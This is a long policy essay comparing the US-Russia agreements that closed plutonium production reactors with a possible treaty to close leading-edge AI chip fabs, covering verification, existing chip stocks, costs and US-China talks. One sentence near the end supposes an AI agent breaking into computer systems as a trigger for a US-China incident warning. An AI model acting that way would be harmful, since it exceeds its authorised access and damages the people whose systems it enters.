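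The 2003 bargain worked partly because everyone could tell when the replacement was sufficient. Engineers could estimate how much heat a city needed from its size and climate, and measure how much a boiler delivered. Demand for computing has no such limit. If an agreement said that fabs would close when older lines could "meet civilian needs", the fabs' owners could always argue that those needs had grown. The drafters would have to set a number in advance, such as a monthly output of 16-nanometer wafers, and accept that many customers would want more.

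Fab owners would also profit from every delay, whereas Rosatom was losing money on the Zheleznogorsk reactor. TSMC's gross margin was about 60 percent in 2025, so its leading-edge lines earned around $3.6 billion a month in gross profit. A company earning that much would have a strong incentive to report that the replacement was not ready.

### Compensating workers and regions

TSMC's leading-edge lines would earn about $44 billion in gross profit over a full year, more than 40 times the total cost of the coal plants. Governments would not have to replace all of that profit, because TSMC could use some of the buildings and staff for other chips. But the reactor program gives little guidance on compensation at this scale. The US and Russia took years to settle who would pay for two power plants, and Russia asked only for energy and help with jobs, not for lost profits.

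The losses would also be concentrated in a few places. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan, and many more work for its suppliers. Taiwan's exports grew by about a third in 2025, largely because of AI servers and chips. South Korea exported about $173 billion of chips that year, nearly a quarter of its total exports, though most of those chips were memory. AI is the fastest-growing part of the business in both economies, so even a ban limited to accelerators would be expensive.

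The record on jobs is more encouraging. Early predictions of job losses can be far too high when a large employer has other work, as happened at Seversk. Texas Instruments offered a job to everyone at the fab it bought in Lehi. Older chip lines need many of the same engineers and technicians as the closing fabs, so a region that received these lines could keep much of its workforce. Governments would do better to put the replacement lines where the closing fabs are than to pay people to stop working, even though the skills needed for a restart would then stay nearby.

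### Delay without prevention

Civilian dependence delayed the closure of the reactors but did not prevent it. The three reactors that heated cities closed seven to ten years late, after the United States had spent roughly $1 billion, and about 10 extra tons of plutonium went into storage. Closure was possible because the replacement used ordinary technology that could not make plutonium, one government was willing to pay nearly all of the cost, and the owner wanted to stop losing money on the reactors.

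Leading-edge fabs currently have none of these advantages. Governments could replace part of what the fabs supply with older processes, a small reserve and longer-lasting devices, but replacing all of it would require rebuilding the ability to make AI accelerators. No one would be left without heat during the transition. The reactor case therefore supports closing fabs only if governments are willing to leave civilians with slower and more expensive computing than they have now, a kind of loss that Russia did not have to impose on the people of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk.

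## What closing named plants leaves out: existing stocks and other plants

A treaty that closes listed plants does not restrict existing stocks. It may also fail to restrict what those plants make between the agreement and their closure, or what other plants make at any time. Output before the agreement was by far the largest of these quantities for Russian plutonium, but for AI chips, output between agreement and closure could easily exceed all earlier output.

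### Russia's plutonium stock

Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, estimates that Soviet and Russian reactors made 145 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 8 tons. About 17 tons went into nuclear tests and waste, or sank with three submarines. That leaves 128 tons, which NTI divides as follows:

| Part of the stock | Tons | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from the last three reactors | 15 | The 1997 agreement bans it from weapons and lets Americans monitor it |
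| Warhead parts in the store at Mayak | 25 | Russia has pledged not to use it in weapons |
| Everything else | 88 | None |

The agreement's checks on stored plutonium covered about 12 percent of the stock. Diakov thought Russia needed roughly 25 tons for the 4,600 warheads it was believed to keep in service or active reserve. Russia had 88 tons available for weapons, enough to supply that arsenal three times over without using the monitored plutonium.

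Russia has never published a full account of its stock, so Diakov reconstructed it from memoirs and historical documents about the reactors. Uncertainty about how quickly engineers raised each reactor's power produces an error of about 5 tons either way, and uncertainty about the power levels they reached produces an error of about 6. Combined, these errors give the 8-ton margin. The range of 120 to 136 tons is wider than the amount under monitoring. Nobody outside Russia could have confirmed the ban by checking whether the total had grown, so monitors had to look at the reactors and the containers.

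The 25 tons at Mayak are under weaker restrictions than they once were. In a 2000 agreement, Russia promised to turn them into reactor fuel, along with 9 tons of the newer plutonium. It suspended the agreement in 2016, saying it would still keep the material out of weapons, and formally withdrew in October 2025. Slivyak (2025), in *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money for Plutonium*, argues that the withdrawal sounds more serious than it is, since both countries already had enough weapons to destroy the world several times over. The 1997 agreement still covers the 9 tons, but only Russia's promise now keeps the other 25 out of weapons.

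Existing stocks have also been a problem in negotiations over a proposed worldwide ban on making bomb material. In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials named them as one of the two most contentious issues. Governments that wanted only to stop production called the ban a "cutoff" treaty, while those that also wanted to restrict existing material left the word out. The panel's own draft covered civilian stocks, declared surpluses and fuel for naval reactors, but not the material that governments were keeping for weapons.

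### How monitors checked the new plutonium

The 1997 fact sheet reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy describes two checks on stored plutonium. American monitors would periodically inspect the tags and seals on the containers. They would also measure the contents of randomly chosen containers to confirm that the plutonium was weapon-grade and newly produced.

The measurements were necessary because tags and seals do not show what was in a container to begin with. Russia could have filled the containers with plutonium from civilian power reactors and kept the weapon-grade material.

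Inspectors can answer both questions with a gamma-ray detector, without opening a container. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so inspectors can compare the strength of those rays to measure how much plutonium-240 is mixed with the plutonium-239. They can estimate the plutonium's age because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the plant separated the plutonium.

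Detailed readings would have revealed the material's exact composition, which was secret. One solution is an instrument that shows only whether the material passes. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed such techniques for surplus warhead parts. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an inspector could learn whether a canister held more than a set amount of weapon-grade plutonium, but nothing else about the design.

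Random sampling can catch large frauds cheaply. If a fraction *f* of a large number of containers are fakes, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the containers were fakes, measuring 45 would give monitors a 90 percent chance of finding one. If 1 percent were fakes, monitors would need to measure about 230 for the same chance. One percent of 15 tons is 150 kilograms, enough for 37 weapons at 4 kilograms each, but it would hardly matter to a country with 88 unrestricted tons.

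### Why 4.5 to 9 tons became 15

The upper end of the agreement's estimate is nine tons, which equals six years' output at 1.5 tons a year. This matches Perry's explanation that nine tons was the expected output from early 1995 until 2000, when the last reactor was due to be converted. The conversion did not take place, so the total kept growing.

Estimates of the final amount differ. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) gives 18 tons (10 at Seversk and 8 at Zheleznogorsk), citing one unnamed source, while Diakov's total is 15. They differ almost entirely on Zheleznogorsk, where Diakov estimates that the last reactor made only 4.5 tons between 1996 and 2010 because it ran at reduced power. To make 8 tons between late 1994 and mid-2008, that reactor would have needed to produce nearly 0.6 tons a year, more than the roughly 0.5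 tons a year Diakov gives for each of the similar Seversk reactors at full power. Fifteen tons is therefore more believable, and it would put the plutonium made after 2000 nearer 9 tons than 10.

Russia has since moved the Seversk plutonium to Zheleznogorsk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, a reference page with figures for the start of 2024, describes all 15 tons there as subject to periodic monitoring by American inspectors. The page lists no visits, so it is better evidence that inspectors still have the right to monitor the plutonium than that they have done so recently.

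The dispute over whether to start counting plutonium in October 1994 or when the agreement was signed looks minor in retrospect. Russia produced 3.6 to 4.5 tons in the roughly three years between those dates, about 3 percent of its stock, and the compromise counted nearly all of it, as the Americans wanted.

A similar dispute over chips would involve most of the stock. If the number of accelerators doubles every year, seven eighths of them are less than three years old. Owners would also have a strong reason to buy as many accelerators as they could before the starting date. Russia had no such reason to speed up its reactors, because it could not use the extra plutonium in weapons and did not need it.

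### The reactors outside the list

The agreement did not cover two large reactors that Russia was running at the Mayak complex in Ozersk. The Soviet Union had started Ruslan in 1979 and Lyudmila in 1988 to make tritium and other isotopes. The 1994 annex published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials names five reactors at Ozersk, but not these two. The White House's 1997 count also excludes them. It lists 13 Russian reactors and shows only three still running, which were the three in Siberia.

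Both reactors were still operating when Diakov wrote in 2011, and three quarters of Lyudmila's capacity went to medical isotopes. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* also describes isotopes as their main product but notes that they can still make tritium. The United States had left its K reactor out of the annex, probably because it could make tritium too. The annex did include Ozersk's IR-AI reactor, which had mainly tested materials from 1967 to 1987 and whose plutonium was too impure for the weapons program to use. Each government seems to have listed the reactors it could do without, rather than every reactor that could make plutonium.

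A tritium reactor can be switched to making plutonium. By the 1970s, France's two Célestin reactors could make more tritium than the country's warheads needed, so the operators turned to plutonium and other isotopes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the reactors made 700 to 800 kilograms of plutonium between 1982 and 1991, at 0.6 to 0.7 grams per megawatt-day of heat.

Diakov gives Ruslan's power as 1,100 megawatts and Lyudmila's as 800. If they matched the French rate and ran for 300 days a year, together they would make 340 to 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, about a third of what the three Siberian reactors produced. Russia would first have to redesign the fuel, and might do worse than France. Russia's stock was so large that this would add 0.3 percent a year to it, which made the omission of the two reactors tolerable.

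The list also left out civilian plants. France probably took about 340 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium from Phénix, a reactor that also generated electricity. Russia's separated civilian plutonium grew from 47.7 tons at the end of 2009 to 64.9 tons at the end of 2023. That increase is larger than all the plutonium that the 1997 agreement placed under monitoring, although civilian plutonium is much less attractive to weapon designers. Russia also has about 680 tons of highly enriched uranium, another bomb material. All four of its enrichment plants still operate, though they mostly make reactor fuel.

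Drafters of a fab agreement could make the same mistakes with military fabs, research lines and plants that officially make other products. They would have less room for error, because the existing stock of AI chips is small enough that new output still matters.

### The installed stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips counts every chip equally, although the newest do several times as much work as the oldest. In January 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that total capacity was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If that pace continued, capacity would have reached the equivalent of about 37 million H100s by October 2026. That figure is roughly compatible with the chip count, because many newer chips each do the work of two or more H100s.

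How long the chips stay in use depends on whether owners can replace them. The large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, but that is an accounting estimate. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. When supply is short, owners keep old chips longer. Google said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

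Meta reported that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors caused 148 interruptions and faulty high-bandwidth memory caused 72. At that rate, about 9 percent of the accelerators would have such a fault each year. Technicians can fix some of these faults, but chips may fail more often as they age, and spare parts would run out after the fabs closed.

### How much would remain after closure

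If a constant share *r* of the remaining chips fails or is scrapped each year, a stock of N₀ shrinks after *t* years to

N(t) = N₀(1 − r)ᵗ

A constant rate is a simplification, because most of the chips would be young when the fabs closed. The last row of the table instead assumes that every chip works for exactly six years and the stock had been doubling yearly before the closure. All figures are in millions of chips, starting from 20.2 million.

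| Retirement | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 18.2 | 14.7 | 11.9 |
| 20% a year | 16.2 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% a year | 14.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Every chip lasts six years | 19.9 | 18.0 | 10.3 |

A rate between 10 and 20 percent seems most likely, since owners who could not buy new chips would look after their old ones. That would leave between 6.6 and 11.9 million chips after five years. If the stock had been doubling every year, that would be about as many as the world had a year or two before the closure.

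Computing capacity would fall more slowly than the number of chips if the oldest and least powerful chips failed first. Owners could also run chips at lower power to make them last, or repair servers with parts from broken ones. If 10 percent of chips failed each year, about a third would still work after a decade. Closing fabs would therefore cap the stock immediately but take years to reduce it much, so governments that thought the existing chips were dangerous would need another measure for those.

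### What a delay would cost

Running the Siberian reactors for ten more years, at 1.2 tons of plutonium a year, would have added about a tenth to the roughly 118 tons that Russia had at the end of 2000. For chips, the effect of a delay in closing fabs depends mostly on how fast the stock is growing. A stock that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a delay of *T* years.

| Stock and growth | Size after 1 year's delay | Size after 10 years' delay |
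|---|---|---|
| Russian plutonium, 1.2 tons a year | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| AI chips, constant output of 10 million a year, no retirements | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| AI chips, doubling every three years | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| AI chips, doubling every two years | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| AI chips, doubling every year | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| AI capacity, growing 3.3 times a year | 3.3 times | About 150,000 times |

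No one can say much about a ten-year delay, as the ten-year column shows, and the 150,000-fold figure is not a serious forecast. The thousandfold figure assumes that capacity doubles every year for a decade, which the electricity supply might prevent. Today's accelerators use perhaps 30 gigawatts, including cooling. If chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend, a thousand times the capacity would need about 35 times the power, or over 1,000 gigawatts. That is about 30 percent of the electricity the world now generates.

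For short delays, the comparison depends much less on the assumed growth rate. The delay in closing the Siberian reactors added roughly 8 percent to Russia's stock. AI capacity, growing 3.3 times a year, increases by 8 percent in just over three weeks. If it doubled only every three years, the same increase would take four months. Under any of these assumptions, then, a delay of a few months in closing fabs would add as large a share to the existing stock as the reactors added in more than seven years.

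Much of this difference comes from timing. Diakov reports that the first Soviet production reactor made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 in 1949, together enough for about nine weapons at 4 kilograms each. From 1966 to 1990, the Soviet reactors together made about 4.5 tons a year. An agreement to close Soviet reactors in 1950 would have been very sensitive to delay, as an agreement to close fabs would be now. By the 1990s, though, Russia had built up most of the plutonium it would ever have.

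### Finding fabs that nobody declared

In 1991, inspectors discovered a secret enrichment program in Iraq, which showed governments how much a list of declared plants can miss. The IAEA's governing board then authorized stronger rules, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report all their nuclear-related activities, not only their nuclear material. The agency can ask to visit almost anywhere to check the report and may also sample the environment over wide areas. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the United States accepted the same rules but kept the right to refuse access for national security reasons.

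An agreement on fabs could copy the right to visit suspicious sites, but wide-area sampling would be less useful for finding fabs than for finding reprocessing plants. A reprocessing plant releases radioactive krypton, which has few other sources, while the fluorine-based gases from a leading-edge fab also come from older fabs and display factories.

New construction would be easier to find. A leading-edge fab needs a very large clean room, a strong power supply, and plants for pure water and gases, and it takes years to build. Satellite images would almost certainly show the building, but they might not reveal what was inside. American intelligence had this problem with China's first enrichment plant, at Lanzhou. The International Panel on Fissile Materials recounts that analysts had photographs of the building and thought it could hold only about 1,800 compressor stages, when weapon-grade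 uranium required 4,000. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but dust from the 1964 test showed that it had used uranium.

A plant can also come to produce more than its declared capacity. Soviet engineers raised their first production reactor from 100 megawatts to 900 by pumping more water through it, using better alloys and protecting the graphite with nitrogen. SMIC has similarly used older lithography machines to print finer patterns than they can make in one pass, by exposing each layer several times. Inspectors would therefore have to check permitted fabs for improvements as well as search for new fabs.

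A secret fab that processed 5,000 wafers a month could make about 1.26 million accelerators a year, if it had the memory and packaging. That is 6 percent of the present stock. Five years after a closure, with 20 percent of chips retiring each year, a year's output would equal 19 percent of the remaining stock. Hidden chip production would therefore become more valuable as the declared stock shrank, whereas hidden plutonium production was nearly pointless for Russia because it already had so much plutonium.

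### Keeping track of the machines

The supply of lithography machines is the best protection against secret fabs. A fab of that size would need about three EUV machines, or 1 percent of the roughly 300 that ASML has sold. An inventory would have to account for every machine, which ASML's records make feasible. Plutonium accounting was never that exact, and an error of about 5.5 percent, like Diakov's, would mean losing track of 16 machines.

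Diverting an EUV machine from a closed fab would mean breaking its seals, moving dozens of crates, and reassembling it without ASML's help. Buying a new one secretly would require ASML's cooperation. Tracking a few important components, such as Zeiss mirrors and light-source modules, would also let inspectors detect an attempt to build or repair a machine elsewhere.

Immersion machines would be harder to track. ASML sells more than 120 a year, Nikon in Japan also makes them, and used ones are resold. China has bought heavily since 2023 and probably has several hundred. An inventory limited to EUV machines would miss immersion machines, which SMIC already uses to make advanced chips.

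China is also trying to end its dependence on foreign machines. Its toolmakers NAURA and AMEC already supply equipment for depositing and etching films. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion machine. In December Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. On either schedule, China would have no EUV machine in production in late 2026.

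For a few years, then, ASML's records would cover every EUV machine in production use. After that, inspectors would need similar records from Chinese toolmakers, and the Chinese government would have to let foreigners see them. The drafters would do better to list toolmaking plants from the start, including those that have not yet sold a machine.

### Getting more from the existing chips

Better algorithms could make up for a shrinking stock of chips. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued for five years after a closure, each remaining chip would do the work of about 180 at the time of closure. Even with only a third of the chips left, developers would have about 60 times the effective computing power they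 had at closure. With a halving every 14 months, they would still have about six times what they had at closure.

On these figures, closing fabs would not stop AI from improving. By contrast, better design can reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needs but cannot keep halving it, so the 15 tons in storage will never supply 180 times as many weapons.

However, progress in algorithms would probably slow after a closure. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and they would have fewer and older chips to train them on. Some past improvements also gave large savings only in large models, so the recent trend partly reflects the growth in computing that a closure would end. Even so, with 20 percent of chips retiring each year, effective computing would fall only if algorithmic efficiency took more than about three years to double, which is less than a quarter of the recent pace.

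A closure would still leave far fewer chips than continued production. After five years of yearly doubling, there would be 32 times as many chips as today. Five years after a closure, there would be a third as many as today, a nearly hundredfold difference that doesn't count any algorithmic progress the chip shortage prevented. Closing fabs could therefore slow AI a great deal, but a government that wanted to stop it at a particular level would also have to limit how people used the chips they already had.

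## Why the two governments agreed, and whether states with fabs would

Both countries held far more plutonium than they needed, so the 1997 agreement took away nothing that either military still wanted, and the two sides argued about money, jobs and access. Leading-edge fabs, by contrast, make some of the most sought-after goods in the world.

### What each side wanted in the 1990s

The United States had stopped making plutonium for weapons by the end of the 1980s, so it gave up very little by promising not to resume. In 1988 Soviet officials told the United Nations that they also meant to end production eventually, according to Perry.

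NTI gives several reasons why ten Soviet reactors stopped between 1987 and 1992, none of which depended on an agreement with Washington about reactors. Arms treaties signed in 1987 and 1991 reduced the need for new warheads, and Moscow stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1991. The economic crisis left less money for defense. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had made people wary of old reactors, and Russians were learning about earlier accidents at the plutonium plants.

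Dismantled warheads were meanwhile adding to the surplus. When O'Leary and Mikhailov announced their deal in March 1994, the Los Angeles Times quoted her as saying that continued production "makes little sense in this day and age". Mikhailov said that eight years earlier he would not have imagined it in his "most fantastic dreams". In 1986, the Soviet reactors were making about 4.5 tons of plutonium a year. A government's view of a strategic material can evidently change completely in less than a decade, though in this case the change took the end of the Cold War.

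Russia's defense ministry stopped paying for new plutonium later that year. That left Minatom without a buyer and made American money for converting the reactors more attractive.

Washington was willing to pay because it feared theft and wanted a worldwide ban on making bomb material. President Clinton had proposed such a ban in September 1993, and American officials thought Russia had to stop production first. Living standards in the plutonium cities had fallen well below those of the surrounding areas, which made it more likely that someone would steal and sell material. *Russia Vows Not to Make Plutonium for Bombs*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the signing in September 1997 coincided with a former Russian security chief's claim that dozens of suitcase-sized nuclear bombs had gone missing. The Kremlin dismissed the claim, but such reports made spending $80 million on the reactors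 seem worthwhile.

Russia had more plutonium than the United States, but this gave the United States little reason to worry, because it had several times as much as its warheads needed. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the latest estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), puts the American stock at about 88 tons, with 38.4 tons in weapons or available for them and 49.4 tons not directly available. Russia has 128 tons of weapon-grade plutonium.

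### What pulled the other way

Russian officials worried about jobs from the beginning. In February 1994 Chernomyrdin wrote to Gore that any solution had to address the "social needs" of the two regions. The Americans could have taken this to mean heat and electricity, but Perry says it later became obvious that Chernomyrdin also meant the thousands of jobs at the reactors.

Minatom held out for new nuclear plants, while local officials in both regions kept supporting coal and gas. American officials feared that money for Minatom's reactors would encourage it to continue with reprocessing and breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use. Conservatives inside and outside the ministry suspected that American defense and intelligence agencies would use the project to spy.

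Some members of Congress resisted too. John Myers, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the Department of Energy's budget, objected to the department's spending on the reactors. In March 1996 another House committee refused the department's request for $3.5 million. A month later, an amendment sponsored by Richard Hastings restored the money. Hastings represented much of the Hanford area, where the laboratory working on conversion had its staff, so jobs could help the project as well as hinder it.

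All these opponents cared about something other than the plutonium. Perry's account mentions nobody in either government who argued that the weapons program needed more of it. Money could satisfy Minatom, power plants could replace the reactors' heat, and reciprocal visits could ease the suspicion of spying. These concessions might not have satisfied a general who thought the country needed more warheads.

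### The demand for AI chips

The most serious objection to the precedent is that neither side still wanted the weapons plutonium made by the reactors closed under the agreement, whereas companies and governments in 2026 are competing to buy AI accelerators.

Nvidia, which designs most of them, reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. That is about $1.2 billion a day, which is more than the United States spent in total on replacing the Siberian reactors.

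Nvidia is also buying far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of these commitments in its next financial year, which covers most of 2027. If governments closed fabs that year, they would also have to decide who paid for the broken contracts.

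The chipmakers are growing nearly as fast. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC will invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and expects spending to keep rising. According to Zheng's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, up from about 58 percent in 2025. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that supply was still far short of demand and that customers kept asking for more.

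TSMC has nearly 25 projects under construction, according to Wei, as quoted in *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), an account of the same earnings call. The company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. Neither the United States nor Russia was building a plutonium production reactor in 1997. An agreement on fabs would have to cover half-built plants on which the owners had already spent billions of dollars.

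These figures show that closing fabs would be very expensive, but governments could still want to do it. They already ban many products that people would gladly buy. The United States already tries to limit China's supply of AI chips by restricting sales of accelerators and chipmaking machines, but it has not been willing to accept a similar limit at home. In the 1990s, by contrast, it asked Russia to stop producing plutonium for weapons after it had stopped doing so itself, which made the request much easier for Russia to accept.

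### Could demand fall?

Supporters of closure can reply that demand for a product may collapse once people accept that it is dangerous, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1988 that it would stop making them. But the gases were a small part of DuPont's business, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Fab owners would have no comparable substitute to sell, because an older process good enough for modern phones can also make AI chips.

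The reactor case supports this reply less than it seems to. Governments had known since 1945 how dangerous plutonium was, and they kept making it for more than 40 years. They stopped because they had enough and because the rivalry had eased. Fear of accidents also contributed, but it concerned the reactors rather than the plutonium. By analogy, states might stop making AI chips once they had more than they could use, but by then the stock would be so large that closing the fabs would achieve little.

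A fall in chip sales would not by itself show that buyers had accepted the danger. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong says that chipmakers would quickly feel a cut in spending, whether it came from funding costs or from AI labs slowing the development of new models. Buyers who had only run short of money would come back when credit got cheaper. Better evidence would be:

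- A government cuts its own purchases of AI chips although it can afford them, as Russia's defense ministry did with plutonium.
- AI companies leave accelerators idle, or give up capacity they have reserved, and say that safety is the reason.
- A government closes an advanced production line before any agreement requires it, as both sides did with most of their reactors.
- A government offers to pay for a rival's closure and accepts the same limit at home.

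None of this is visible in late 2026. The Straits Times also reports growing fears about AI and calls for American labs to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such a call in September. Nvidia's supply commitments still rose by $111 billion in the quarter that included September. Some of those contracts were probably under negotiation before that month, so it is a little early to conclude that the warnings had no effect on orders. But even a company that slows its work on new models may want more chips to run the ones it has.

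### Who would have to agree

Two governments were enough to close the reactors because each controlled everything it needed to make plutonium. At least six would have to cooperate on fabs:

| Government | What its companies supply | Main companies | Likely objection to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, some leading-edge fabs, memory, many chipmaking machines | Nvidia, Intel, Micron, Applied Materials | Loss of its lead over China |
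| China | Its own advanced fabs and a growing range of machines | SMIC, Huawei, NAURA | A permanent place behind the United States |
| Taiwan | Most leading-edge chips and much of the packaging | TSMC, ASE | Loss of its largest industry and of a reason for others to defend it |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, some leading-edge chips | SK Hynix, Samsung | Loss of a large share of exports |
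| Japan | Photoresist, wafers, chipmaking machines | Tokyo Electron, Rapidus | Waste of public money spent on reviving its chip industry |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines in commercial use | ASML | Damage to its most valuable company |

The four smaller producers would probably not get to decide for themselves. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China after pressure from Washington, although their companies lost sales. In 1988 the United States got Taiwan to shut down a research reactor after a senior scientist revealed that Taiwan was secretly working on a bomb. Taiwan is a better example than Russia of a government giving up a plant it still valued. It gave in because it depended on American protection, and neither Washington nor Beijing has a protector that could press it in the same way.

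Taiwan would raise a further difficulty, because China claims it as a province and would not want to sign a treaty beside it. Taiwan could instead accept inspections under a separate arrangement, like the one involving the United States under which the IAEA has inspected its nuclear plants for decades.

Agreement would be harder between the United States and China. Closing every advanced fab on the same day would freeze a large gap in computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. China might demand that the United States give up some of its chips first. The United States might reply that it felt safe enough to sign because of its lead. The United States and Russia could ignore a difference of 40 tons of plutonium because both had too much, but neither the United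 States nor China has too many AI chips.

### Private owners

In Russia one ministry ran the reactors, employed the workers and negotiated the agreements. Its minister, Mikhailov, could promise to close a reactor and then order his own staff to do it. The heads of TSMC, Samsung and ASML answer to shareholders, many of them foreign, and would take part in negotiations only if governments included them.

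Governments already have some power over chipmakers because they license exports and, in some cases, own shares. The US government has held about 10 percent of Intel since August 2025, Taiwan's has held about 6 percent of TSMC for many years, and state funds own much of SMIC. But a government that closed a private fab would face lawsuits and demands for compensation. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and the courts would have to decide whether an order to stop production counted as a taking. An executive agreement like the 1997 one would probably not be enough, since only Congress could provide the money.

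Elon Musk's companies may soon have a stake too, as they are planning a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC is talking to them about using its capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any plant it was involved in. According to Zhang, Wei's general attitude is that TSMC won't leave business to others. A company with that attitude may still obey a law that also stops its rivals, but it would lobby hard against it.

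### Three positions on chip production

People who want to limit or stop chip production are motivated by the danger of advanced AI. If Anyone Builds It argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that building one anywhere would put everyone at risk. Fewer companies can make chips than any other ingredient of such an AI, so it treats stopping chip production as the most dependable way to prevent one from being built. The LessWrong post that proposes dismantling the supply chain goes further, arguing that a government that changes its mind can reopen any factories that still exist. On this view, survival matters far more than the lost sales, and today's high demand is a reason to act quickly.

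Others would limit what people do with chips but let fabs keep making them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty takes this approach because its drafters expect inspectors to be able to track chips and their use, although they fear the same outcome. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development and cooperation between countries, none of which would reduce the number of chips. People who hold this position think production limits would take phones and servers from everyone to stop a few dangerous training runs.

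Governments and chipmakers mostly reject both kinds of limit. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance that would bring the winner economic and military benefits. People who hold this view think a slowdown would help China, which they expect to keep working in secret. Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Others argue, as the AI Frontiers article does, that skills and factories will spread whatever a treaty requires. No large chipmaker appears to have publicly discussed closing its fabs for safety, and chipmakers are investing on the assumption that nobody will ask them to.

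Whether closure wins enough support depends on the people who would limit only the use of chips. There would be little reason to close a fab if data center inspections worked, but chip production would become harder to defend if they failed or if a hidden training run were discovered. A government could therefore come to accept closure without first accepting the campaigners' full argument.

### What the United States and China are discussing

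The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but their published agenda does not include chip production. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that leaving exports of advanced chips to separate meetings might help the talks. That is probably good advice for starting a dialogue, but it would leave out the subject of an agreement on fabs.

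Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that at their September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November. The Americans now call the subject "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not clearly adopt it.

*US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, describes a limited channel between the two countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship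 allows for now. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

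These are useful first steps, and the reactor agreements also grew out of modest contacts. The laboratories' workshops of 1994 and 1995 led to visits and then to an agreement. But by then both governments had said they wanted production to end, and they disputed only the terms. Washington and Beijing have not reached that point with chips. Their dialogue is closer to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, more than 20 years before either began to close its last production reactors.

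### Why the reactors stayed closed when another agreement failed

Governments also have to stay willing. The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000 is a good comparison with the reactor shutdowns because it involved the same two governments and some of the same plutonium. Each promised to get rid of 34 tons of surplus weapon-grade plutonium, and both planned to turn it into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, for civilian reactors.

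The American fuel factory at Savannah River became so expensive that in 2016 the US government proposed diluting the plutonium and burying it instead. The agreement required Russia's approval for a new method, but the Americans did not wait for that approval. President Vladimir Putin argued that the United States could later dig up the diluted material and recover the plutonium.

In October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement. IPFM's *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016), a translation of his order, cites "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its failure to meet its obligations. The law that followed set conditions for resuming the work. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 43*, they included fewer American troops in countries that had joined NATO since 2000, an end to sanctions, and compensation for the damage they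 had done. None of these demands concerned plutonium, and Russia was using an agreement it could do without to press other grievances.

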